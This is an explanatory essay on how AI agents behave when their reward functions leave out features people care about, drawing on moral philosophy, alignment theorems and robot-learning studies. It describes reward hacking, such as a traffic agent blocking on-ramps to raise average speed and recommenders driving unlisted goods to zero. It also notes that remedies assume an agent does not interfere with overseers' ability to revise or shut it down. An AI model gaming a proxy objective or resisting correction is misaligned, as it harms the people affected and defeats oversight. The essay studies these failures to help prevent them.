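Cronk's experiment suggests that a consideration can count differently in different contexts. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that this is how reasons work in general. His view, called moral holism, is that something that counts in favour of an act in one context can count against it, or not at all, in another. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues for it roughly as follows:

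1. Ordinary reasons depend on context. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.
2. Moral reasons are the same kind of thing as other reasons, so it would be strange if they alone always counted in the same direction.
3. Moral considerations can therefore change direction with the context.
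4. A traditional moral principle holds that some feature always counts in the same direction.
5. Morality therefore doesn't depend on principles of that kind.

The last step is known as particularism. In one of Dancy's examples, I borrow a book from you, which would normally give me a reason to return it to you. If I then learn that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks that having borrowed it from you gives me no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a weak reason that the library's claim outweighs.

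W. D. Ross had defended the opposite view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed seven basic duties: keeping promises, repairing wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. Each always counts in the same direction, but other duties can outweigh it. This is close to a weighted sum with a fixed set of features, except that Ross thought that no formula could set the weights and that people had to judge each case. He didn't claim that his list was final. The list has no separate duty to be brave or to respect superiors, which Curry and colleagues found in 32 and 35 of their 60 societies, respectively.

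A defender of Ross can reject the third step by saying that Dancy has misdescribed the reason. On this view, the duty is to return things to their rightful owner, so it never applied to the stolen book. Dancy answers that ownership is a background condition that allows the borrowing to be a reason, rather than part of the reason itself. The distinction makes little difference to an agent. On either account, the right action depends on whether the lender owned the book, so the agent needs to know this.

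The two views make different predictions in some cases. Curry and colleagues mention thieves who cooperate loyally to rob a bank. Suppose two gangs steal the same amount, but in one gang a robber cheats his partners. If loyalty always counts in favour, people should judge the loyal gang's robbery a little less harshly. If loyalty among thieves makes no difference, they should judge the robberies equally. If it counts against the thieves, they should judge the loyal gang more harshly.

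The ethnographic record slightly supports Ross's view. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them between family and group. In these passages, both values still count, and neither becomes bad. But 18 passages is a small sample, and the anthropologists weren't trying to settle this question.

### Turning combinations into features

Even if Dancy is right about context, there may still be principles. In *Principled Ethics* (2006), McKeever and Ridge point out that a principle can include the context, as in "pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering". Mathematically, this adds a feature that is the product of two existing ones.

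In the prayer example, let c be 1 if the robot passes close and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if people are praying and 0 otherwise. The residents' scores are then

R = c − 3cp.

This is a weighted sum again, with a weight of 1 on c and −3 on the product cp. The same method works for any reward function over yes-or-no features:

R = Σ w_S × (product of the features in S)

The sum runs over every possible set S of features, including the empty set, whose product is 1. A fixed set of basic features can therefore pass the representation test no matter how much the features' effects depend on one another, and the methods for learning weights still apply.

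Giving each combination of features its own weight can require a very large number of weights. Oliveira and colleagues' reward function had 18 inputs. If all 18 were yes-or-no features, there would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations and as many weights. If any ranking of those combinations were possible, an agent would need at least about 4.3 million comparisons to identify the right one, even if people never made a mistake. A new user might be willing to make 30. The 4.3 million figure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rankings, since each answer can at best rule out half of those remaining.

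An agent needs far fewer weights if only small combinations of features matter. The 18 features form 153 pairs, so an agent that considers single features and pairs needs 171 weights. Adding all the combinations of three brings the total to 987. These totals leave out the constant term, which doesn't affect comparisons. The number of weights the combination hypothesis requires therefore depends on whether human values mostly involve simple exceptions, such as "not during prayer", or long chains of them.

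Products can't make up for a missing feature, though. If the robot has no feature for prayer, it can't form the product cp. A failure that seems to come from how the robot combines features may therefore come from a missing feature.

### Whether people could learn values without a pattern

Children learn moral words, which is one reason to expect features to combine in simple ways. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people learn terms like "right" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree on how to apply them to new cases. If the acts people call right had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, the examples would give no guidance about the next case. So there must be a pattern, which could in principle be stated.

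If each of the 262,144 combinations in the table could have any value, a learner who knew 1,000 of them could infer nothing about the rest. People learn from far fewer examples than that, so their values can't be arbitrary in this way.

Particularists have two main replies. One is that the pattern may be visible only to someone who already has the moral concept. Acts that people call cruel may share no physical pattern, but a person who understands cruelty can still see what connects them. The other is that learning can rely on similarity to familiar examples, without any rule about which features always count for or against an act. People learn to recognise games or chairs in much the same way.

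The second reply seems right about how people might learn, but it still leaves an agent's designer with most of what they need. A neural network can learn to recognise chairs by finding a pattern in its inputs, even if no one can write down the rule. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument requires only a pattern of this kind. Whether the pattern is short enough to count as a moral principle is a question more about ethics than about learning.

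The first reply is more worrying for a designer because it concerns the agent's inputs. A child learning what counts as disrespectful can draw on everything people perceive and know about one another, but an agent with 18 features may lack the information it needs to find the pattern. So although people can learn a value from a few examples, an agent with different features may not be able to.

### Where new weights are likely to be enough

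The weights-only hypothesis fits best for outcomes that are easy to measure and mean much the same everywhere, such as deaths, money and time. The groups in these studies mostly agreed on whether more of each outcome was better or worse, but differed in how much it mattered. An agent that already measures these outcomes can probably keep the same features for a new group and learn only new weights, at least for choices where little else matters.

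For obligations between people, the features hypothesis has more support. Nearly every society values repaying favours, respecting property and helping family, so an agent could reasonably start with those concepts built in. But it would still have to learn what puts someone in debt, who owns what and who counts as family. Those facts can also change how people value the payoffs, as the results from Au, Gnau and Maasai players suggest, so the agent probably needs some combinations of features too. There is less evidence that groups combine the same features differently. Testing that would require giving several groups the same situations, with the same relationships between the players, and checking whether an exception in one group is also an exception in another.

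New weights on existing features are least likely to be enough for preferences about sacred places, purity and duties to the dead. A robot could learn in one town that people want it to keep away from burial grounds. That preference may well hold in the next town, but the robot would still have to ask someone where the burial grounds are.

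## What a missing feature costs

A delivery robot with no feature for burial grounds may cross one, and the harm could be limited to that one delivery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, thinks a missing feature could do far more harm. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that seeks the feeling of having helped a friend, whether or not it has helped anyone.

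Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several values would ruin the future, though he doesn't say this of every value. He gives no proof in the essay and writes that the full case rests on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts. In each of his examples, the agent optimises extremely hard, controls nearly everything, and has an objective containing nothing that counts against the bad result. We can use a mathematical model to check how much damage those conditions do.

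### Four attributes and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a set of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The agent's objective covers only some of them, and the agent keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Total utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

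Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which is worth 16, and that the two rewarded attributes rise together while the other two fall together:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Agent's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

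The incomplete objective works well for a while, and a designer who checked at the third row would be pleased with it. The last step does the most damage, when the agent gives up 2 points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points of what it measures.

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the objective, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

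Whether people end up worse off than before also depends on where they started. In this example, optimizing an objective that includes J of the four attributes leads to a total of 10√J, which is 10, 14.1, 17.3 or 20 for one to four attributes. If people start at a total of 16, they end up worse off unless the objective includes at least three attributes. If they start at (1, 1, 1, 1), a total of 4, even one attribute is enough to leave them better off.

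### When the loss has no limit

A fall from 16 to 14.1 is hardly a catastrophe. The loss stays small because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Suppose instead that they can, for example because the system makes its users miserable to keep them clicking, and that each point below zero frees one more unit of the budget. The final state then depends on how low the floor is:

| Lowest possible diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement (each) | True total |
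|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| −14 | 8 | −12 |
| −50 | 10 | −80 |
| −350 | 20 | −660 |

The second theorem generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, an agent that fully optimises the incomplete objective will take people to that level or below it if even one missing attribute has a low enough floor. This is true for every choice of listed attributes and every optimisation algorithm, provided that, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a bounded set (more exactly, a compact one). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or leads to a bad state.

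Without that condition, there may be no loss. If the budget were a plain sum, like the utility, moving 100 points from well-being to revenue would leave the total unchanged. The condition tends to hold when each additional point of revenue adds less value or uses more of the budget than the last. The theorem also requires that the attributes compete, since otherwise the agent gains nothing by lowering well-being, and that the agent continue past the third row of the first table.

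The model only partly supports Yudkowsky. When utility is a sum and the floor is zero, the community still has 14.1 points of revenue and engagement, so most of the value remains. His claim that losing one value can make everything else worthless fits better if values multiply. If the total is the product of the four attributes, the best state scores 625, the start scores 49 and the end scores 0. The harm from losing a feature therefore depends on how the features combine, and Yudkowsky's essay doesn't establish that human values multiply.

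### Leaving things alone or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the agent to keep every unlisted attribute at its current level. If the agent's objective also values the listed attributes as the person would with the unlisted ones at those levels, any increase in its score makes the person better off. But the agent would have to avoid changing things nobody has listed for it, which they accept is hard.

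This can also stop the agent from doing anything useful. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, and the other 2 are already split in the best way between revenue and engagement. From (1, 1, 1, 1), the agent could reach (7, 7, 1, 1), which is worth 16.

The other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent could wreck an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unlisted attribute only to free resources for gains in the listed ones. Under that assumption, people should list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from one more unit of resources. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice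 its level. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designer was right to list revenue and engagement first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, so people should switch the agent off.

The guarantee covers only small changes. The agent has to move slowly compared with how often people check on it, and it mustn't interfere with their ability to change the objective.

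Combining the remedies works better than either alone. At each revision, people list the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), they could first list revenue and diversity, which would both move to 5, and then engagement and well-being, which would also move to 5. These two revisions reach the maximum of 20, even though the agent optimises fully each time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges to the best state when utility has diminishing returns and costs are convex.

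However, someone who picks the most sensitive attributes has to know about all of them. In the model, people can put only a limited number of attributes in the objective at once, but they know everything they care about. That may describe a designer with a small engineering budget, but not one who has never heard of the burial ground. For that designer, the remedy depends on somebody noticing that a feature is missing.

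### Agents that stop early

Real agents rarely optimise anything to its limit, so they may stop while pursuing an incomplete objective still does good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most published examples of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its objective but defeats the objective's purpose, have been benign.

Ordinary training can be enough to do damage, at least in simulations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on proxy rewards, stand-ins for a true reward that the agent doesn't see. One agent sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, and its proxy omits the negative political consequences of some decisions. Another controls self-driving cars among human drivers, and its proxy for short commutes is average speed. A third gives insulin to patients, and its proxy puts saving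 money on insulin ahead of their health.

The table shows the true reward for a sensible starting policy and for three ways of training. The penalty in the third column discourages the agent from straying too far from the starting policy.

| Setting | Starting policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | True reward | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
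| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

Limiting the optimisation with a penalty helps. Compared with the starting policy, all three agents did much worse when they trained on the proxy alone and better when they trained with the penalty. These are best cases, though, because the researchers report results for whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way.

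The last column compares the improvement with what training on the true reward achieved. The pandemic agent, whose proxy is the one that leaves a feature out, got only about a fifth of the possible gain. This is a single case, but the result is plausible. A penalty can keep an agent away from extreme policies, but the agent can't learn from it which lockdowns are politically damaging, so people miss out on improvements they could have had.

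Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designer can convey only a little information about what people want, optimising some objective to some limited degree beats acting with no information, provided the uninformed policies aren't all equally good. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right degree.

### Features that usually go together

Leaving out a feature can matter even if it tends to rise with a feature on the list, because optimising the listed feature can break the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the starting policy visits. In normal traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as drivers don't block the on-ramps. But the agent that optimised speed learned to block them, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the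 ramps never got anywhere.

They also prove how much of the benefit survives. If r is the correlation, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where each gain is an improvement over the starting policy in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions departs from the starting policy's. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. With χ² = 4 the bound is −0.25, so the true reward could fall.

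The theorem applies only if the agent never does anything that the starting policy never does. Suppose the human courier always avoided the burial ground. The newcomers' wishes and the robot's score could then correlate perfectly across every recorded route, and no statistic from those records would reveal the missing feature. The bound protects the newcomers only because its condition rules out routes through the burial ground.

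The correlation between a proxy and the goal also doesn't reliably show how the goal behaves at very high proxy scores. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus an error and study what happens to the goal as the proxy gets very large. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the proxy. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, outcomes that score above a high threshold m have an average true value of about 0.8m. Yet among those outcomes, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero as m increases.

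When a reward function is missing a feature, the error in its score is the harm that the agent ignores. If that harm can't exceed 10 points, an outcome with a score of 1,000 is worth at least 990. The danger comes from heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to neglect. An agent that looks for the highest scores then mostly finds the largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation goes from useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

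The result also depends on where large errors occur, not only on how heavy their tail is. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. In one version, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of its previous value. Within this family of heavy-tailed errors, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. A designer would therefore need to know how the ignored harm behaves in the outcomes that ordinary data rarely contain.

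### Goods that don't compete

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute competes with every other, which is often unrealistic. A robot with no feature for the burial ground will still avoid it if crossing takes a minute longer than the alternative route and passes people at the same distance. But if crossing saves even one second, a robot that fully optimises its score will cross every time.

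*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to one that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied in jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers who earn more for higher test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, because both use the same hours. A fixed salary can work better. Similarly, the recommendation system stays at 16 with no reward and ends at 14.1 with two features. Adding an easily measured feature can therefore make the outcome worse if another important one has to be left out.

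An agent may damage an unlisted good even when that good doesn't compete with the listed ones for resources. Another of their examples is a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, so the mechanics mislead customers about what needs fixing. Honesty wouldn't take up any of their time, but it would mean fewer repairs. An agent has a reason to damage an unlisted good whenever doing so raises its score.

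### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. In their model, a designer fixes the objective once, and a very capable agent then pursues it with full knowledge of its environment. The objective depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. They compare the result with two baselines. The first is an agent with no knowledge, which is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. The second is an agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal, which may be disastrous. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold v, chosen between the values of the two baselines.

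If the objective avoids catastrophe on average, then under their assumptions

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × D, where D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

Here q is slightly above the value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most good outcomes won't be possible in the environment the agent faces, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

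With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so the designer would need more than two billion comparisons. In Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent whose outcomes are full records of everything it observes, the objective would need millions or billions of terabytes.

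These figures depend on the drastic assumption that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. Reward features exist to provide that information. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes that have equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but their argument treats all outcomes in a group as equally attainable, which seems unlikely for broad groups.

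If value depends only on 18 yes-or-no features, as in the earlier count of combinations, there are 262,144 groups of outcomes. Whatever the agent does, the outcome falls into one of these groups, so the most attainable group has a p of at least 1/262,144. With the same v and q, the bound is then at most about 610,000 bits. If value is a weighted sum of these features, the designer needs only 18 weights. The theorem is much less worrying for an agent with a short and complete list of features, but it gives no reason to think that such a list exists. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether updating the objective during use would avoid catastrophe.

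### Why careful designers leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue from the history of contracts that designers can't realistically avoid these problems by writing a complete list of features. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation, and economists and lawyers have long recognised that people usually can't write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

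People leave gaps in contracts for several reasons, most of which apply to reward functions too. They can't think of every situation, and working through the unlikely ones may take more effort than it's worth. They may also care about something a court can't verify. Similarly, a designer may care about something that no known method can teach an agent to recognise. Even careful designers can leave gaps. The delivery robot's designers, for example, couldn't have listed the newcomers' burial ground before the newcomers came.

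Leaving a gap in a contract is sometimes the better choice. Parties who expect to know more later may prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a third party settle the matter, instead of committing themselves now. Designers face a similar choice between working longer on a reward function and releasing the agent with a plan to revise it. Releasing the agent first is riskier if it can do serious harm before the revision.

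Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill in what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a standard example of a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the vase isn't part of its reward. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. The worker knows that the employer could charge them for the damage or fire them, and would probably feel bad about breaking the vase anyway.

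They don't suggest writing all such norms into the agent, because they think that would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that an agent will instead need a way to consult a community's norms when its reward function has a gap. A rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

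## Noticing a missing feature and learning it from a person

An agent has to notice that a reward feature is missing before it can ask people about it. Often the first sign is that somebody objects to what it's doing. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the laptop's owner pushes the arm aside. If the robot has no feature for distance to the laptop, it can treat the push as evidence about the features it does have, or conclude that none of them explains the push.

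Most methods for learning rewards treat human input as evidence about the existing features. Even methods that track uncertainty only estimate which weights are correct, and assume that some are. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) gave a robot arm a way to check that assumption.

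### How a robot can doubt its features

The method starts from a standard model of human choice, in which a person is more likely to make a push u if it has a low cost:

P(u) ∝ exp(−β × cost of u)

The cost combines the effort of pushing with how badly the resulting motion scores under the robot's weights. The number β measures how closely people follow this model. At β = 0 they push at random, and as β grows they nearly always choose the cheapest push. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push and use it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person is doing:

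β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is how much people mind the effort. Confidence is high if the person's push was about as gentle as u*. If most of the effort didn't change the features, the person was probably trying to change something else.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. The owner pushes the arm 4 units sideways, away from the laptop, and also 1 unit down, because it's hard to push perfectly level. The gentlest push with the same effect on height is 1 unit straight down. With k = 2 and λ = 1,

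β = 2 / (2 × (17 − 1)) ≈ 0.06.

Someone who really wanted the cup lower might push 1 unit down and only 0.2 units sideways. Then β = 2 / (2 × (1.04 − 1)) = 25.

The usual update would change the weight on height after either push, because height is the only feature that changed. The robot would learn that the owner likes the cup close to the table, and might carry it low over the laptop next time. Bobu and colleagues instead multiply the usual change by the probability that the robot's features can explain the push. If that probability is 10%, the weight changes by a tenth as much.

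To work out this probability from β, the researchers recorded pushes by 12 people. They had told each person what to correct, so they knew which pushes were about a feature the robot lacked.

In a second study, 12 participants corrected the arm as it carried a cup. In half the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. On those tasks, the new method brought the robot's final motion closer to the intended one than the usual update did (p = 0.001). On the other tasks the two methods did equally well, so allowing for a missing feature didn't stop the robot from learning when its features were adequate.

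Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as any better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning something false, and the robot still has no feature for what the person was trying to correct.

### Why noise can look like a missing feature

A clumsy push also gives a low β. In the recordings, pushes about missing features had β values close to zero, while pushes that the robot's existing features could explain had a higher average but varied widely. A single low value could therefore come from a missing feature or a clumsy push, but several in a row are more informative.

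For example, suppose that 5% of the time a person's complaint concerns a missing feature. Suppose also that a push about a missing feature gives a low value 80% of the time, and any other push does so 20% of the time. If the person keeps pushing about the same thing, the chance that a feature is missing rises like this:

| Low values in a row | Chance that a feature is missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
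| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 77% |

A robot that asked for help after every low value would usually be wrong. The table also assumes that one clumsy push doesn't make the next more likely, but someone who is always clumsy would produce the same run of low values as someone with an unusual concern.

People's demonstrations can also look clumsy because the robot's model of a good demonstration is wrong. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping a cup close to a table. The robot had a feature for this, which added up the cup's distance to the table at every step, so the best motion under that feature was to move the cup straight to the table and keep it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. The robot couldn't clearly identify the feature from a single demonstration, though it could from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish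 a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

The robot makes the opposite mistake when a missing feature resembles one it has. In another test, the same number of people moved the cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, but none for distance to a person. From one starting position, none of its features fitted the demonstrations, and its confidence was correctly low. From another, some of the paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and for those the robot was confident that the person cared about the laptop.

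Adding features makes this mistake more likely because it creates more ways to explain any one demonstration. The remedy is more varied data, since a wrong explanation is less likely to fit demonstrations that start from many different positions.

Noticing a missing feature also depends on keeping more data than the existing features use. The arm can sense the sideways part of a push even though its reward function doesn't use it. The delivery robot has no such extra data at the burial ground. Hill Road and Orchard Lane have the same value on every feature, so the model predicts a 50% chance for each whatever β is, and the robot's confidence never falls.

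A record of street names would be enough for the robot to detect the problem. If the newcomers had no preference, the chance of all hundred choosing Hill Road would be less than one in a million trillion trillion. The robot could run this check without knowing anything about burial grounds, but not if it had kept only minutes and metres.

### What to do in the meantime

When a robot has low confidence in its features, the simplest response is to stop and ask. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for tasks that a person and a robot do together, such as moving an object. They suggest that a robot working on its own near people could dismiss corrections it can't explain. That is reasonable if someone bumped the arm by accident, but if the push was deliberate, the robot will keep carrying coffee over the laptop.

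A more cautious response is to avoid outcomes on which the possible reward functions disagree. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, provides a set of such functions. As Bobu and colleagues describe it, the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. That function presumably leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. Many other reward functions would lead to the same behaviour there, and the robot has to consider all of them.

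The method's standard example is lava. Suppose a designer tests a robot only on maps with dirt and grass, and gives each step on dirt a weight of −1. The robot then comes to a map with lava. No test map had any lava, so the designer's choices provide no evidence about its weight. The robot can cross with two steps on dirt and two on lava, or go around with eight steps on dirt:

| Possible weight on lava | Score for crossing | Score for going around |
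|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | 18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it considers the three weights equally likely and maximises the average score, it crosses. It goes around only if it follows a cautious rule, such as choosing the route whose worst possible score is highest. The same rule would make it avoid a harmless patch of gravel it had never seen, so caution can lead to many needless detours in places where a lot is new.

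The robot must also have a feature that distinguishes lava from dirt, even if nobody has given that feature a sensible weight. This method therefore doesn't help with the burial ground, where all the robot's possible reward functions score the options equally.

Choosing questions by disagreement has the same blind spot. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* trains three neural networks on the same feedback and picks pairs of motions for a person to compare. It favors pairs for which each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ. If two networks give the first motion a 100% chance of being better and the third gives it 0%, the formula values the answer at about 0.92 bits of information. If all three give each motion a 50% chance, the formula values the answer at zero. A robot that used this rule with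 its two features would never ask the newcomers to choose between Hill Road and Orchard Lane.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), a robot that notices something is missing asks a person to teach it only the missing feature, then works out how much that feature matters. The robot could instead ask for full demonstrations and learn a new reward function from raw measurements, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues thought this was an inefficient use of people's time.

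The person teaches the feature with "feature traces". To teach "close to the laptop", they place the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guide it away until they're comfortable with the distance. They do this about ten times, in different directions and from different heights. The feature only has to keep getting weaker along the way, so they don't have to put a number on any position, which people do badly.

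A small neural network φ then learns to give each position a feature value. It uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, but compares the strength of one feature at two positions instead of the overall reward of two outcomes:

P(feature is stronger at s than at s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

Every position on a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a short movement provides a lot of comparisons. A trace with 31 positions gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. Many of these pairs are nearly redundant, but the person only has to make ten movements to produce them.

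The ordered pairs don't connect one trace to another. The network could give values from 10 down to 5 on the left of the laptop and from 3 down to 1 on the right, and every pair would still be in the right order. Training therefore minimises a sum of two losses:

L = − Σ log P(s stronger than s′) − c Σ [log P(s stronger than s′) + log P(s′ stronger than s)]

The first sum runs over the ordered pairs. The second runs over pairs of starting points and pairs of end points, and c sets its weight. The two points in each of these pairs should have equal values. For one pair, the expression in square brackets adds about 1.39 to the loss if the values are equal and about 1.63 if they differ by one, so training brings the two values closer. Ten traces add 45 pairs of starting points and 45 pairs of end points. If a trace has to start or end partway, the person can give a percentage instead.

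The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero, which leaves its behaviour unchanged for the moment. It then returns to the push that it couldn't explain. Suppose the laptop feature adds up to 6 along the robot's planned path and to 2 along the path that the push implied. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

0 + 0.1 × (2 − 6) = −0.4,

so being near the laptop now lowers the reward. Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most, because earlier work had found that people more easily correct one thing at a time. The robot then plans a new path and carries on.

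Nobody had to demonstrate the whole task, and the robot learned the weight from the original push. This is a practical reason for a robot's features to match the concepts people use. Once the robot has the right concept, it can learn how someone feels about it from very little evidence, so it makes fewer mistakes while learning.

### How well the robot learned

The researchers taught a real robot arm six features, including keeping a cup upright and staying further from a person's front than from their sides. They checked the learned values at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Distance to the table and distance to the laptop needed only four traces each. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which involved avoiding two objects and, to a lesser extent, the space between them.

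They then compared the method with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations and raw positions. In these tests the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant to the task, and lacked a third. The comparison network had the same two features and more data, with an average of 61 positions in each demonstration.

The reward learned with feature traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). It also led to better motions between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001). The comparison network didn't improve consistently with more demonstrations, up to the maximum of ten.

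In the longer 2022 version of this work, Bobu and colleagues also tested a robot that began with no features at all. Combined with tests of features taught by novices, the results look like this:

| Who taught the features | What the robot lacked | Result against learning from raw positions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on the real arm | One feature | Better |
| Experts, on the real arm | Every feature, for a task that needs one | Similar behaviour |
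| Experts, on the real arm | Every feature, for tasks that need two or three | Better |
| Novices, in a simulator | One feature | Better |
| Novices, in a simulator | Every feature | No reliable difference |

The novices were 12 people from a university campus, 11 of them men and all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they used a cursor to drag a simulated arm around a screen, which several found frustrating. They practised on one feature and then taught three more with ten traces each. Their features were much more accurate than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.096), but with so few people, that doesn't show the two groups were equally good.

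A single feature taught by a novice still gave a better reward than a network trained on raw positions (p < 0.0001), even though the network had expert demonstrations on the real arm. That advantage disappeared when novices had taught every feature in the reward. Errors in several features may have added up, but the comparison was also unfair to the novices, who had to teach through a screen. So traces look most useful for filling a gap in an otherwise good list of features.

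Learning from raw measurements may also work better with more varied feedback. In simulations for *Unified Learning*, a robot learned a reward from scratch using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. On two cup-carrying tasks, it did about as well as a method that had all the relevant features from the start. But the test scored only the robot's final motion on each task. Bobu and colleagues checked whether the reward was right across the arm's whole reach, which matters more for a robot that will move on to new tasks.

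### What different kinds of teaching convey

People can teach a robot in several ways, which differ in what they reveal and what they demand of the teacher:

| Kind of teaching | What it reveals | What it costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | What matters and how to trade it off, mixed together | A full performance of the task |
| Correction | Something wrong with the current motion | Little effort, but someone has to be watching |
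| Comparison of two motions | Which one is better overall | At most one bit per answer, and no reason |
| Feature trace | How strong one feature is in different places | About ten movements, and no weight |
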